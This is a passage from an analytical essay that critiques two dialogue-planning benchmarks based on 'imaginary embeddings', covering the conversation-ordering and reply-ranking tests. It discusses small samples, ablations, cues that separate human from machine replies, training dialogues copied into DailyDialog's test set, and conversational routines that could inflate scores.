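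With a gap of three turns, greedy choice was still right 48.09% of the time on 183 dialogues, only about 15 points above chance. This is the ordering test's best evidence that the opening of a chat predicts something several turns later, but the score could also come from cues in the goals themselves. *Imaginary Embeddings for NLP*, the PyPI page for the researchers' software package, has a toy example with the goals "great to hear that !", "Want to go for a walk ?" and "Bye !". A reader could put "Bye !" last without seeing the history. A later section covers how far such cues can explain the scores.

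The history did help on the booking corpus when the first goal was the next utterance. The chain's accuracy rose from 52.99% to 65.81%, and its accuracy against the reverse order rose from 85.47% to 93.16%. The gains were much smaller with a gap of one turn (66.46% to 67.08%) or two (48.11% to 51.89%). The overall gain is uncertain because the main table gives the chain's average without the history as 58.72%, while the three detailed results average 55.85%. The history added about 3 points if the first figure is right, or about 6 if the second is.

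### Are two turns a long distance?

Despite the name "long-term planning evaluation", each link in the true chain spans only two turns in the main results. The test dialogues were new to the network, but it had trained directly on pairs of utterances two turns apart, with a target of 0.6. The first and third goals are four turns apart, but the score for the true order doesn't include a comparison between them.

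Goals four turns apart are a harder test, because the training target for such pairs is only 0.2. The chain ranked the true order first in 37.25% of these cases on DailyDialog, or 47.06% with speaker tokens. Adding the history raised these scores to 41.18% and 56.86%. Greedy choice scored much higher, at 78.43%, because the second and third goals are so far from the history that they are less likely to be mistaken for the first. Greedy choice can therefore improve as the goals move apart, even if the scorer provides no information about the more distant ones.

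Only 51 dialogues were long enough for the wider spacing, so the score of 37.25% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The score is probably above the 20% chance level, but it is unclear whether it beats the 33.3% that a symmetric scorer could reach by luck.

### What the ablations show

The ablations are the versions with flat targets. One kept the window of five turns but ignored distance within it, and the other trained only on directly neighbouring utterances. The table shows how often the chain put the true order first of five, where chance is 20%:

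| Training | DailyDialog | Booking corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Sloping targets, no speaker tokens | 49.99% | 58.72% |
| Sloping targets, speaker tokens | 51.60% | 56.83% |
| Flat targets over five turns | 33.69% | 54.62% |
| Neighbouring utterances only | 25.69% | 41.52% |

The sloping targets mattered a lot on DailyDialog. The version with flat targets also did worse against the reverse order, at 68.04%. The version trained on neighbours reached only 58.31%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

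It isn't obvious why the slope helps so much, since flat targets contain enough information for this test in principle. If the network learned them exactly, ABC would have a chain score of 2, each partly correct order 1, and the reverse 0, so the scorer would make no mistakes. The slope must therefore help the network learn in practice. One possible reason is that flat targets set the same high similarity for a reply and for a remark five turns later, although distant utterances are usually much less closely linked.

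The result for neighbouring utterances suggests that a model mostly has to train on utterances two turns apart to learn to order them. Learning which utterance directly follows another was barely enough on DailyDialog. However, neighbouring utterances always come from different speakers, while the three goals all come from one. Erker and colleagues noticed that the version trained on neighbouring utterances had trouble with utterances from the same speaker in the reply-ranking test on the booking corpus, so its low ordering score could come from the change in speaker as well as the change in distance.

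On the booking corpus, flat targets performed almost as well as sloping ones. For greedy choice, they scored slightly higher than the embeddings without speaker tokens (66.63% versus 66.30%). When dialogues follow a fixed sequence, knowing the exact distance seems to add little to knowing which utterance comes earlier.

### Small samples and uncertain positions

Most of DailyDialog's 1,000 test dialogues are too short for this test, so the samples range from 385 dialogues down to 51. Even with 385, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points. The main averages also weight the three settings equally, although the samples differ in size and the longer dialogues appear in all three. The large gaps between the scores and chance are reliable, but a difference of a point or two between scorers means little.

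The sample sizes also make it unclear where the goals were. By the paper's definition, a history of two utterances, a spacing of two turns and no gap should require a dialogue of only seven turns. But the ordering test used 385 DailyDialog dialogues, the same number that Erker and colleagues had in the reply-ranking test for a setting that needs nine turns. They had 534 for a setting that needs seven. On the booking corpus, the ordering test used 234 dialogues, which also matches the reply-ranking count for nine turns (234) and not the count for seven (417).

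The software may have required two more turns than it used, or the goals may have come two turns later than the definition says. In the second case, the 70.13% for greedy choice would be for a goal three turns after the history, which would be more impressive. Accuracy would still fall with distance in either case.

The embeddings behind these results are out of date, since Hugging Face also marks the version without speaker tokens as deprecated. Erker, Mai and colleagues tested their newer triple-encoders on choosing the next utterance and on the reply-ranking test, but not on the ordering test. The software package includes the ordering evaluation, so other researchers can run it on their own dialogues. But they can't repeat the booking experiments with the original models, because licence restrictions prevented those models from being shared.

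### When the true order is debatable

Some of the orderings counted as errors may not be real mistakes. Erker and colleagues show two easy DailyDialog examples, in which a reader can follow the conversation without the other person's replies, and two in which the scorers failed. One failure comes from an emergency call. Such calls tend to start with the location of the incident, but one of the goals is "I haven't checked yet", which could answer many questions. The researchers themselves found these goals very difficult to order. In the other failure, they say the order predicted by greedy choice and by the chain plus history arguably made more sense than the order in the real conversation.

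Other ordering tests face the same problem. *BeDiscovER* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models understand the structure of texts, includes a task in which a model puts a paragraph's shuffled sentences back in order. The model at least sees every sentence in that task, whereas the dialogue test leaves out the turns between the goals. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), Kang, He and colleagues point out that scrambled sentences often have several valid orders, so they used fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have only one accepted order.

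The test accepts only the order in the transcript as correct, even if the conversation could just as naturally have gone another way. Erker and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a perfect score out of reach. A human benchmark would show how far out of reach it is, especially if people ordered the goals both with and without the conversation history.

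## Can a known later utterance pick out the reply that leads to it?

A planner has to choose what to say next, and the ordering test doesn't involve that choice. The reply-ranking test comes closer, since the scorer has to find a speaker's real reply among machine-written ones.

### Building and scoring an item

Erker and colleagues cut each DailyDialog conversation after two, five or ten turns, and DialoGPT generates 100 candidates for the next turn from this history. For the booking corpus, GODEL generates the candidates from histories of two to five turns. Both models choose each token at random from the most likely options, so the candidates vary. They then add the real reply, for a total of 101 candidates. The goal utterance comes one to four turns after the real reply in the original conversation.

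The scorer ranks each candidate *r* by cos(B(*r*), A(*g*)), its closeness to the goal *g*. The history isn't in this formula and affects the ranking only because the chat model used it to generate the candidates.

In the kitchen conversation, suppose the history is the remark about painting and the reply about time off. The real next turn is "I have two weeks in August and nothing booked." DialoGPT might generate alternatives such as "I know, my back is killing me" or "I can't, work is too busy." If the goal distance is three, the goal is "The fjords must be lovely." The scorer succeeds if it ranks the August reply near the top.

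The chance levels are 4.95% for Hits@5 and 9.9% for Hits@10.

### The headline figure of 61.56%

The paper's abstract reports "strong evidence of planning capability over multiple turns" and gives a figure of 61.56% "over 3 turns". This is the Hits@10 score in one setting, with a history of five turns, a goal three turns after the reply, and a scorer that uses speaker tokens. The real reply ranked among the top ten candidates in 237 of 385 dialogues. The test didn't involve steering conversations, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model reaches a goal.

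The stricter Hits@5 score in the same setting was 48.83%. Without speaker tokens, Hits@10 was only 23.64%, or 91 dialogues. The Hits@10 scores for the two shorter histories were:

| Goal distance | Who says the goal | History 2, no speaker tokens | History 2, speaker tokens | History 5, no speaker tokens | History 5, speaker tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | Partner | 50.54% | 78.54% | 43.26% | 77.53% |
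| 2 turns | Same speaker | 31.44% | 33.87% | 31.52% | 29.23% |
| 3 turns | Partner | 33.33% | 60.52% | 23.64% | 61.56% |
| 4 turns | Same speaker | 31.65% | 32.02% | 22.60% | 24.15% |

The score with a two-turn history is almost the same as in the headline setting, so the headline result isn't a fluke. But that result depends on both the speaker tokens and who says the goal. When the goal is one turn closer, the same person says both the reply and the goal, and the score with speaker tokens drops from 61.56% to 29.23%.

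With speaker tokens, the paper reports an average Hits@5 on DailyDialog of 63.49% for goals said by the partner and 27.78% for goals said by the same speaker. Three of the five partner settings in the detailed results have a goal distance of one turn, so the higher average mostly reflects how well the scorer matches a reply with the response immediately after it.

### Why the partner's utterances are easier

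Erker and colleagues say the advantage of partner goals is to be expected, since a speaker can greatly influence what the partner says next. This is plausible when the goal is one turn away. For example, if someone asks where you would like to go, you will probably name a place.

The speakers' influence on each other doesn't explain why a goal three turns away was easier than one two turns away, because a reply's influence should fade as the conversation goes on, whoever is speaking. It also doesn't explain why the advantage depends on giving the scorer speaker tokens. The speakers' influence on each other was the same whichever scorer ranked the replies, but without the tokens, the three-turn goal was only slightly easier than the two-turn goal after a short history, and harder after a longer one.

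The cause probably has more to do with the scorer. With speaker tokens, it uses separate vectors for partner goals and same-speaker goals. The vectors for partner goals may capture more useful patterns, such as which questions go with which answers. They may also separate human replies from machine-written ones more clearly. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

### Requests and statements of information

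Erker and colleagues also asked what makes a conversation plannable, and concluded that requests are significantly easier to plan than statements of information. The evidence comes from the booking corpus. Without speaker tokens, and with the goal in the very next turn, Hits@5 went up and down with the length of the history:

| History | Hits@5, goal 1 turn away | Hits@5, goal 3 turns away |
|---|---|---|
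| 2 turns | 20.83% | 31.19% |
| 3 turns | 51.17% | 15.83% |
| 4 turns | 18.17% | 17.44% |
| 5 turns | 45.80% | 16.24% |

At the two high points in the middle column, requests were twice as common as in the corpus overall, and statements of information were 38% less common. The candidates' similarity scores were also more spread out there, so the scorer separated the candidates more clearly.

Their explanation is that the information itself often has little effect on what follows. A restaurant booking agent who asks "How many people?" will hear a number next, so the question is easy to match with its answer. But whether the customer says "four" or "six", the agent will probably go on to ask about the time. A later utterance therefore does little to help the scorer rank one number above the other.

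The last column of the table shows that a reply after three or five turns loses its advantage when the goal is three turns away, even though the reply's place in the dialogue is the same whichever later utterance serves as the goal. Without speaker tokens, requests were therefore easier to match only with the immediate answer.

With speaker tokens, the request-heavy positions did better at both distances when the partner said the goal, averaging about 70% Hits@5 compared with 60% for the other positions. They did slightly worse when the same speaker said the goal (38% compared with 43%).

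The analysis also compares positions in the dialogue rather than individual requests and statements. Because speakers alternate, one person gives the replies after three and five turns, and the other gives those after two and four. If the first is usually the booking agent, the difference could be between agents and customers as much as between requests and statements. The analysis covers only bookings, so it doesn't test whether questions make small talk easier to plan.

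### Triple-encoders

The triple-encoders that Erker, Mai and colleagues developed bring the history into the ranking by averaging the vectors of pairs of utterances.

In training, the network encodes two utterances from a dialogue and a third that comes after both. The earlier of the pair gets the token B1 and the later one gets B2. The average of their vectors should be close to the third utterance's AFTER vector. The target for this closeness is the sum of the pair's original targets, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. For utterances one and two turns before the third, the original targets are 0.8 and 0.6. Their sum, 1.4, is the largest possible, so the new target is 1. For utterances three and four turns before, the sum is 0.6 and the new target is about 0.47.

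The network also trains on pairs in which one or both utterances come from elsewhere, with a target of 0. To score these pairs correctly, it has to learn which utterances belong together rather than give a high score whenever one of them is relevant.

To rank replies, the scorer averages each candidate with every utterance *uᵢ* in a history of *n* utterances:

score(*r*) = cos(B2(*r*), A(*g*)) + (1/*n*) Σ cos((B1(*uᵢ*) + B2(*r*))/2, A(*g*))

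Suppose the history is "My flight leaves at six," the goal is "We'd better call a taxi," and the candidate replies are "The car won't start" and "You'll be in Norway by nine." Let the invented vectors be (1, 0) for the history, (1, 1) for the goal, (0, 1) for the car reply and (1, 0) for the Norway reply. Each reply has a similarity of 0.71 to the goal, so the original scorer ranks them equally. Averaging the history with the car reply gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of 1 to the goal. Averaging it with the Norway reply gives (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.71. Adding each reply's two similarities gives 1.71 for the car reply and 1.41 for the Norway reply.

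On DailyDialog, triple-encoders raised the average Hits@5 from 25.50% to 39.37%, and Hits@10 from 34.99% to 48.44%. Most of the gain came from the new training. Hits@5 was still 38.45% when Erker, Mai and colleagues switched off the averaging at test time and compared each candidate with the goal alone.

The baseline of 25.50% is surprisingly low, since the original paper's two averages with speaker tokens, 27.78% and 63.49%, have a mean of about 46%, which is higher than even the improved score. The later paper doesn't explain the difference, so its scores can be compared with one another but not with those in the original paper.

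### Whose ability does the score measure?

DialoGPT generated the candidates for both the old and new scorers, with the same sampling settings and corpus. Hits@5 still rose by 14 points with the new scorer. DialoGPT's planning can't have improved, because the model hadn't changed, so the score can't be read as a measure of its planning ability.

The ablations in the first paper vary the scorer even more. With GODEL as the generator and the goal in the next turn, Hits@5 on the booking corpus was 6.99% for the scorer trained with flat targets over five turns and 66.12% for the one trained only on neighbouring utterances.

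Improving the chat model could even lower the score. If a model wrote many replies that led naturally to the goal, some of them would rank above the real one, and the test would count each one as an error. A model that wrote 100 irrelevant replies would make the real one easy to find. Erker, Mai and colleagues released evaluation code that accepts any language model as the generator, but a higher score with a different generator might only mean that its replies were easier to rank below the real one.

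The test also ends once the scorer has ranked the replies. Unlike tests where a model has to steer the conversation, it doesn't send the top reply to a partner and check whether the conversation reaches the goal. A reply can be close to the goal and still be a bad thing to say. In one of Erker and colleagues' examples, the goal is about fruit, and the scorer ranks a reply asking for a "pint of wine" above one about beer. Wine may be closer to fruit, but the reply isn't a valid answer to what the other person said. In another example, the goal is "You're right", and the top-ranked reply would start an argument.

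Ranking can still be useful inside a system that steers a conversation. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model the history, a speaker's goal and a list of possible strategies. The model forecasts how the whole conversation would end under each strategy and scores the strategies accordingly. This requires judging consequences, whereas the reply-ranking test only checks whether the scorer identified the reply someone actually gave.

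### One human reply among 100 machine replies

The real reply is the only candidate that a person wrote. The goal is also human-written, so a scorer could do well just by matching the style of the two utterances. It could even do well without using the goal, if it tended to give human replies higher scores regardless of what they were compared with.

Software can tell human replies from model-generated ones. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to do this with human replies on Reddit and replies by DialoGPT. Given the preceding conversation and one reply of each kind, but no later turns, it scored the human reply higher 88.0% of the time.

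That accuracy would correspond to an average rank of about 13, because a classifier that scores the real reply above each machine reply 88% of the time would place about 12 of the 100 machine replies above the real one. In the reply-ranking test for partner goals on DailyDialog, with speaker tokens, the average rank was 12.9. A scorer that was not given the goal could therefore match the best averaged result on DailyDialog, if it were as good at spotting human replies there as Gao and colleagues' classifier was on Reddit.

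But Gao and colleagues trained their classifier on DialoGPT's replies, while the imaginary embeddings were trained without them. When they trained a version only to distinguish real replies from random human ones, it scored the human reply above DialoGPT's just 41.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. The imaginary embeddings were trained more like this version, so they may not favour human writing at all.

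Other results from the same paper make the problem hard to dismiss. Gao and colleagues also trained models to predict which of two human comments would get more replies or upvotes. These models had never seen machine-written text either, but they preferred human replies over DialoGPT's 64% to 67% of the time. A 67% preference rate corresponds to an average rank of about 34, close to the average ranks for same-speaker goals in the reply-ranking test on DailyDialog, which were 32.6 with speaker tokens and 34.6 without. Human replies may be more specific or engaging, and a scorer could pick up on that without being trained to detect machine-written text.

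People find human and model replies much harder to tell apart. In the human evaluation in *DialoGPT* (2019), raters found the human reply more human-like in 50% of comparisons and the 345-million-parameter model's reply more human-like in 45%. The paper describes this gap as not statistically significant, although its table gives a p-value of 0.0001. The gap is small either way, but a scorer can use cues that people overlook. For example, DailyDialog often has a space before a question mark, as in "Do you have a fever ?", which is unusual in the Reddit comments that DialoGPT learned from.

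Using a newer chat model wouldn't necessarily solve this. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that language models' utterances were significantly more positive than those in two human chat corpora, except for a reasoning model on one of the corpora. If the goal is a complaint, a grumpy human reply may stand out among 100 cheerful ones. *Semantic Delta* (Scantamburlo, 2026) found that language models' dialogue also concentrated more on a single theme than human dialogue did. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who saw a real and a simulated group discussion side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one in 39% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

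### Shared topics and copied dialogues

Unlike the machine replies, the real reply also comes from the same conversation as the goal. The machine replies usually share the general topic, since they respond to the same history. But if the real reply mentions August and the goal mentions a holiday, a scorer can match the two by meaning without learning how one leads to the other.

The PyPI example for the first paper's software shows how easily this can happen. The goal is "I am hungry", and the candidates are "Want to eat something out ?" and "Want to go for a walk ?" An ordinary measure of similarity in meaning would probably also choose the invitation to eat.

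A reply can lead to a goal partly because the two share a topic. Mentioning a holiday, for example, makes later talk of holidays more likely. But the reply and the goal can also be similar because of something that came before both. Someone writing a practice dialogue may have decided in advance to write about booking a trip, and so put travel words into several turns. The reply then helps predict the goal, but saying it in another conversation might do little to bring the goal about.

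Some of the dialogues weren't new to the scorer either. DailyDialog's test set contains copies of its training dialogues, probably because different language-learning websites share material. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) reports 134 exact copies among the 1,000 test dialogues. *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (2022) reports 228 under a looser definition, which includes dialogues with at least three identical turns in the same places.

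Copies can greatly inflate results. In *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) trained a small language model to write replies and measured how much their wording overlapped with that of the real replies. The score fell from about 34 on the original DailyDialog test set to about 8 after they removed the copies and close matches.

The effect on the reply-ranking test is probably smaller. If 22.8% of the 385 dialogues behind the headline figure were copies and the scorer got every one of them right, its Hits@10 on the others would still be about 50%, five times the chance level. The version without speaker tokens was trained on the same copied dialogues and reached only 23.64%, so training on a dialogue doesn't guarantee success on it.

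### Swapping the goal

A simple control would show how much of the score depends on the goal. The experimenter would keep the history, the real reply and the 100 machine replies, but replace the goal with an utterance from the same position in another dialogue. Matching the position would prevent a goodbye from replacing a question from the middle of a conversation.

The real reply has no connection with the new goal. If the scorer relied on the link between reply and goal, Hits@10 should fall to about 9.9%. If it stayed at, say, 40%, most of the 61.56% would have come from something else, such as the real reply being the only one written by a human. Neither paper reports this control.

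Replacing the goal with one from a dialogue on a different topic would remove both the shared topic and the link between the turns. To separate the two effects, the experimenter would also need to try a goal from another dialogue on the same topic. A scorer that only matched topics would still rank the real reply highly, while one that had learned where this particular conversation was going should rank it lower.

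The published results contain a partial substitute. Without speaker tokens, a candidate's vector doesn't depend on the goal distance, so only the goal changes. With a two-turn history on DailyDialog, moving the goal from the next turn to the one after lowered Hits@10 from 50.54% to 31.44%. Some of that fall may come from the change in dialogues, since fewer were long enough for the later goal, but at least part of the score probably depended on the goal. Moving the goal further made almost no difference: the score was 33.33% at three turns and 31.65% at four. A preference for human replies or a match in topic could produce this plateau. With a five-turn history, however, the score kept falling until the third turn, so distance seems to have mattered there.

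The booking results were more extreme. The version trained only on neighbouring utterances gave the real reply an average rank of 9 when the goal was the next turn, but 74 when it was four turns away, much worse than the chance level of 51. A general preference for human replies can't explain this change, because the real reply was human in both cases. The likely cause is which speaker says the goal. This scorer had learned that an agent's words come next to a customer's. If some of GODEL's replies sounded like the wrong speaker, the real reply would have an advantage when the other speaker said the goal and a disadvantage when the same speaker did. The goal therefore affected the ranking, but perhaps only by indicating whose turn it was.

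### What fixed positions allow

As in the ordering test, taking utterances from fixed positions produces some items that nobody could plan for. Erker and colleagues therefore argue that their embeddings should perform better than the results suggest, and they propose using dialogues that people have checked for plannability.

They also report that sampling more freely from the generator gives more varied replies, but more of them are unlikely things to say. Even with the settings they chose as the best compromise, they got some candidates that might lead to the goal but that a person would be unlikely to say in that context.

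Erker, Mai and colleagues add the opposite problem, that the real reply may be unlike anything the chat model would write and also be the only candidate that can lead to the goal. This makes an item easier because there are no other plausible replies. Errors in the test can therefore raise the score as well as lower it, and it is unclear whether a fairer test would give a higher or lower one.

They defend fixed positions as offering "an unbiased comparison between the different models". That is reasonable for the choice of items, since nobody picked dialogues that suited one scorer, and an unplannable goal is unplannable for all of them. But two scorers can succeed on the same items for different reasons. One that is more sensitive to human style or shared topics can score higher without being any better at predicting where a reply will lead.

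## What besides planning can produce a high score?

People wrote all three goal utterances in the ordering test, and the utterances come from one conversation, so a scorer can't succeed by telling human writing from machine writing, as it might in the reply-ranking test. But it can still put them in order for reasons that have little to do with where the conversation was heading. This is true of any test that involves restoring the original order of a text.

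### Routines that span several turns

Conversation analysis is a branch of sociology that studies recordings of talk to find out how speakers coordinate their turns. In *Opening Up Closings* (1973), two of its founders, Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks, described adjacency pairs. These are two consecutive utterances by different speakers, in which the first calls for a particular type of second. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal.

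The ordering test never uses both halves of such a pair, because its goals are at least two turns apart. But pairs can combine into longer routines. Suppose someone asks "Could you pick me up on Friday?", the friend asks "What time?", the first person says "About six", and the friend says "Sure." Here one question-and-answer pair is nested inside another. The first person's two utterances are two turns apart, which is the test's usual spacing, and anyone could put them in order without seeing the rest, even though neither speaker had to think beyond the previous turn.

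Endings work in a similar way. Schegloff and Sacks observed that people rarely just stop talking. One speaker first offers to end the conversation, often with only a "well" or an "okay", giving the other a chance to bring up anything still unmentioned. If neither has anything to add, they say goodbye. "Well, I should let you go" and "Bye" can therefore come from the same speaker, two turns apart and in a fixed order. Most DailyDialog conversations are short, so the third goal often comes within a few turns of the end.

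A scorer could order the goals without relating them to one another, by learning how late in a conversation each kind of remark usually comes and sorting the goals accordingly. Erker and colleagues plotted the vectors of the first four utterances of 100 dialogues and noticed that opening utterances tended towards one side and fourth utterances towards the other. However, only the fourth utterances had the AFTER token, which may explain the separation.

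One ablation suggests that recognising greetings and farewells isn't enough to produce a high score. The version trained only on neighbouring utterances could also have learned that little comes before a hello or after a goodbye, but it ranked the true order above its reverse only 58.31% of the time, compared with 79.17% for the full method. Routines in the middle of a conversation, such as discussing a price before paying, could account for some of the difference.

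### Order without a plan

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave a more general reason not to infer plans from orderly behaviour. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system treated each user action as a step in a plan for the copying job. It could detect only a few of the users' actions, so it often misinterpreted what was happening when they did something for another reason.

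Suchman argued that people use plans to prepare for action and to describe it afterwards, but that plans don't determine what people do from moment to moment. Her best-known example is a canoeist who studies a set of rapids and plans a route between the rocks. Once in the water, the canoeist has to respond to the current. The plan helps put the canoe in a good position, but it can't specify every stroke. A later description of the descent could easily make it sound as if the canoeist had simply carried out the plan.

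A conversation that runs from complaint to apology to refund can look planned even if each speaker only responded to the last remark. So a high ordering score isn't evidence that the speakers had plans. It also isn't evidence that they had none, since Suchman accepted that people make and use plans.

Her argument is a much weaker objection to the claim that conversations are predictable. If routines put remarks in a regular order, that order is predictable, whatever produced it. But routine only lets a scorer predict the kind of remark that comes next, such as a farewell. The scorer couldn't predict from routine alone that a chat about painting a kitchen would turn to Norway.

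### How much do types of utterance reveal?

*Dialogue Coherence Assessment Without Explicit Dialogue Act Labels* (Mesgar, Bücker and Gurevych, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on routine. One of the models it tested received a label for each utterance but none of the words, and learned which labels tend to follow which. DailyDialog has four labels, for giving information, asking a question, making a request or suggestion, and agreeing or offering to do something. The model had to choose between a real dialogue and a version with its utterances in random order.

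The method chose correctly 68.2% of the time on DailyDialog, where chance is 50%. When the researchers shuffled only one speaker's utterances, which is closer to the ordering test, it scored 62.7%. On Switchboard, a corpus of telephone calls, the corresponding scores were 99.7% and 99.2%. Switchboard has 42 labels instead of four and about 192 utterances per conversation instead of eight, so shuffling can be detected in many more places. The higher scores therefore don't mean that telephone calls are more routine.

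Words give much more information about the order of a conversation than labels do. A neural network that read the words but not the labels reached 94.2% on fully shuffled DailyDialog conversations. One of the paper's examples shows why. A speaker introduces an uncle, and the other says he looks strong and asks what he does. The first replies that he's a captain, the other says he must be brave, and the first says "Exactly!" If the second speaker's two utterances switch places, "Exactly!" becomes the reply to a question about the uncle's job, which makes no sense. The switch doesn't change how often each label follows another, so a model that only counts pairs of labels can't tell the two versions apart.

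Routine may also explain part of any score above 68.2%, however. "It's a size ten" and "It's forty dollars" both give information, but in a shop the size will usually come first. A network that reads the words can learn that routine, even though four labels can't represent it. Erker and colleagues don't report an ordering score based on labels alone, so the share of their result that comes from routine is unknown.

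### Training on the test's own task

Researchers have long used a similar task, the Shuffle Test, to measure whether models recognise coherent writing. The model has to tell a document from a copy with its sentences in random order. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), Laban, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on this task with *Wall Street Journal* articles. It reached a record 97.8% accuracy after less than ten minutes of training on one graphics processor.

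"Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text: Re-Thinking the Shuffle Test" concludes that a model might score well on the test either because it recognises incoherence or because it has learned features peculiar to shuffled documents, and that accuracy doesn't separate the two. It cites earlier work in which models that improved on the Shuffle Test didn't necessarily get better at related tasks, such as ranking machine-written summaries. It proposes banning training on shuffled text and testing models only on what they have learned from other tasks.

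An ordinary language model can take the test if the experimenter calculates the probability the model assigns to each version of the document and counts the less probable one as its guess at which was shuffled. The medium-sized GPT-2 was right 91.2% of the time on the newspaper articles, close to the previous record of 93% for models trained on the task.

Laban and colleagues then made the test harder by moving blocks of sentences and keeping the order within each block. Their documents had at most 20 sentences. Shuffling single sentences can break up to 19 transitions, but shuffling blocks of five can break only three. These were the results:

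| Text and reader | Single sentences | Blocks of five |
|---|---|---|
| News, people | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| News, GPT-2 | 95.3% | 85.3% |
| Legislation, GPT-2 | 98.7% | 94.5% |
| Reddit stories, GPT-2 | 89.5% | 53.8% |
| Average of the three, GPT-2 | 94.5% | 77.9% |

The paper's abstract compares the model's fall from 94% to 78% with a score of about 95% for people. But people took only the news version, where the model lost 10 points rather than 17. GPT-2 still evidently relied heavily on the transitions between neighbouring sentences, and without most of them it did little better than guessing on Reddit stories. The dialogue ordering test is well designed in this respect because its goals are never next to each other.

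A scorer can also score highly because it was trained on a task very like the test. Imaginary embeddings, for example, learn from pairs of utterances up to five turns apart, including pairs in reversed order. This training is fair for testing whether conversations are predictable, but not for testing whether a chat model learns the order of utterances from chat training alone.

There is also some evidence that training of this kind teaches more than how to spot shuffling. Mesgar and colleagues trained a version of their network on dialogues in which they had replaced one utterance with a random one from elsewhere. This version never trained on shuffled dialogues, but it could tell them from real ones about 93% of the time, only 3.2 percentage points below a version that had. A network can therefore learn much of what it needs to know about order in dialogue from a different task.

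More recent language models can restore the order of short texts without special training, but training still helps. *BeDiscovER* includes five-sentence stories, each with 120 possible orders. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, put 75.7% of the stories in exactly the right order. A much older kind of model, which researchers fine-tuned for the task in 2023, managed 89.1%. On film plots, the longest texts, GPT-5-mini got only 23.0% completely right. The stories and plots are public, so some may have been in its training data, and newer models may well score higher.

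The wording of the prompt can also change the score substantially. When Kang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to unscramble four-character expressions, it succeeded 20% of the time when it answered directly and 62% when it reasoned first. A language model that fails to order utterances when it answers directly may still be able to order them.

### Copied dialogues

A scorer can also do well by memorizing answers from its training data. Wen and colleagues split each DailyDialog dialogue into samples, each consisting of a context and its reply, and found that 23.15% of the test samples were identical to training samples. Their small model scored far lower once they removed the copies.

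Their overlap measure is twice the number of words that two texts share, divided by the total number of words in both. They computed it separately for the contexts and the replies and kept the lower figure, so two samples that both begin with "hello" don't count as copies unless the replies also match. In one of their examples of memorisation, the model responded to "Nice to see you, Patrick" by greeting someone called Bob and congratulating him on his team's win. Nothing in the input mentioned Bob or a match, but the training set contained the same exchange.

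Erker and colleagues trained on 11,118 dialogues, the size of the original training set. They merged consecutive utterances by the same speaker, removed dialogues with very long utterances, and say they did no other pre-processing. Their training data therefore almost certainly still contained the copies.

Nobody has measured how much the copies raised the ordering scores, but it is possible to work out a worst case. Researchers have put the share of copies among the 1,000 test dialogues at 13.4% or 22.8%, depending on how they define a copy. Suppose that copies are equally common among the dialogues long enough for the ordering test, and that the scorer got every one of them right. The table shows what the chain scorer's results without speaker tokens would then be on the remaining dialogues:

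| Assumed share of copies | True order first of five | True order above reverse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 79.2% |
| 13.4% | 42.3% | 75.9% |
| 22.8% | 35.2% | 73.0% |

Even in the worst case, the scorer could still tell the true order from its reverse, but similarity alone might explain its first-of-five result. That result would be 35.2%, barely above the 33.3% that a scorer could reach with no information about direction.

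The real effect is probably smaller. The version with flat targets trained on the same dialogues, including pairs of utterances two turns apart, and put the true order first only 33.69% of the time. If 22.8% of its test items were copies and it got them all right, its score on the others would be about 14%, below the 20% expected from guessing. So either it hadn't memorised all the copies or the share of copies was lower. Erker and colleagues also trained for only five passes through the data. Wen and colleagues found that memorisation can build up over many more. On a corpus of film subtitles with the same problem, their model's score was still rising after 1,000 passes.

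The same copies affect other results on DailyDialog's standard split, including the 94.2% that Mesgar and colleagues report. They can't explain the high ordering scores on the booking corpus, which has its own test dialogues.

### Tidy dialogues and remarks that fit anywhere

Even without copies, DailyDialog's practice dialogues may be easier to put in order than real talk. Mesgar and colleagues note that these dialogues contain no interruptions or noises such as "uh-oh". In Switchboard, two strangers talk on the telephone about one of 70 given topics, but they can drift away from it.

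When the researchers replaced one utterance with a random one from another conversation, the network that used no labels could tell the real conversation from the altered one 81.9% of the time on DailyDialog but only 53.6% on Switchboard, hardly better than guessing. One wrong utterance is harder to find among 192 than among eight, but length can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers instead moved one utterance to the wrong place in the same conversation, the network still detected the change in 80.6% of the Switchboard cases. It seems that many remarks in a telephone call could have come from almost any other call.

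Some utterances are backchannels, such as "uh-huh", which show that the listener is following. Andreas Stolcke and colleagues (2000) classified 19% of Switchboard utterances as backchannels. Like "oh, okay", a backchannel gives almost no clue to when it occurred in the conversation.

Such remarks lower the highest achievable score. If one of three goals could go anywhere, even a perfect scorer can only order the other two and guess where the third belongs, so it would rank the true order first a third of the time. If two or three of the goals could go anywhere, it would have to guess the whole order. With goals taken at random from conversation in which 19% of utterances are backchannels, a perfect scorer would rank the true order first of five only about 67% of the time. It would still prefer the true order to its reverse about 95% of the time, because any two goals with a recognisable order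 are enough to tell the two apart.

Interchangeable remarks produce a low score even if the rest of the conversation is predictable, whereas routine, training and copies can all produce a high score without any knowledge of where the conversation is going. DailyDialog probably has fewer interchangeable remarks than spontaneous talk, so a score of 50% on DailyDialog likely overstates how well the same scorer would do on recordings of people chatting.

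### Do chat models notice the order of turns?

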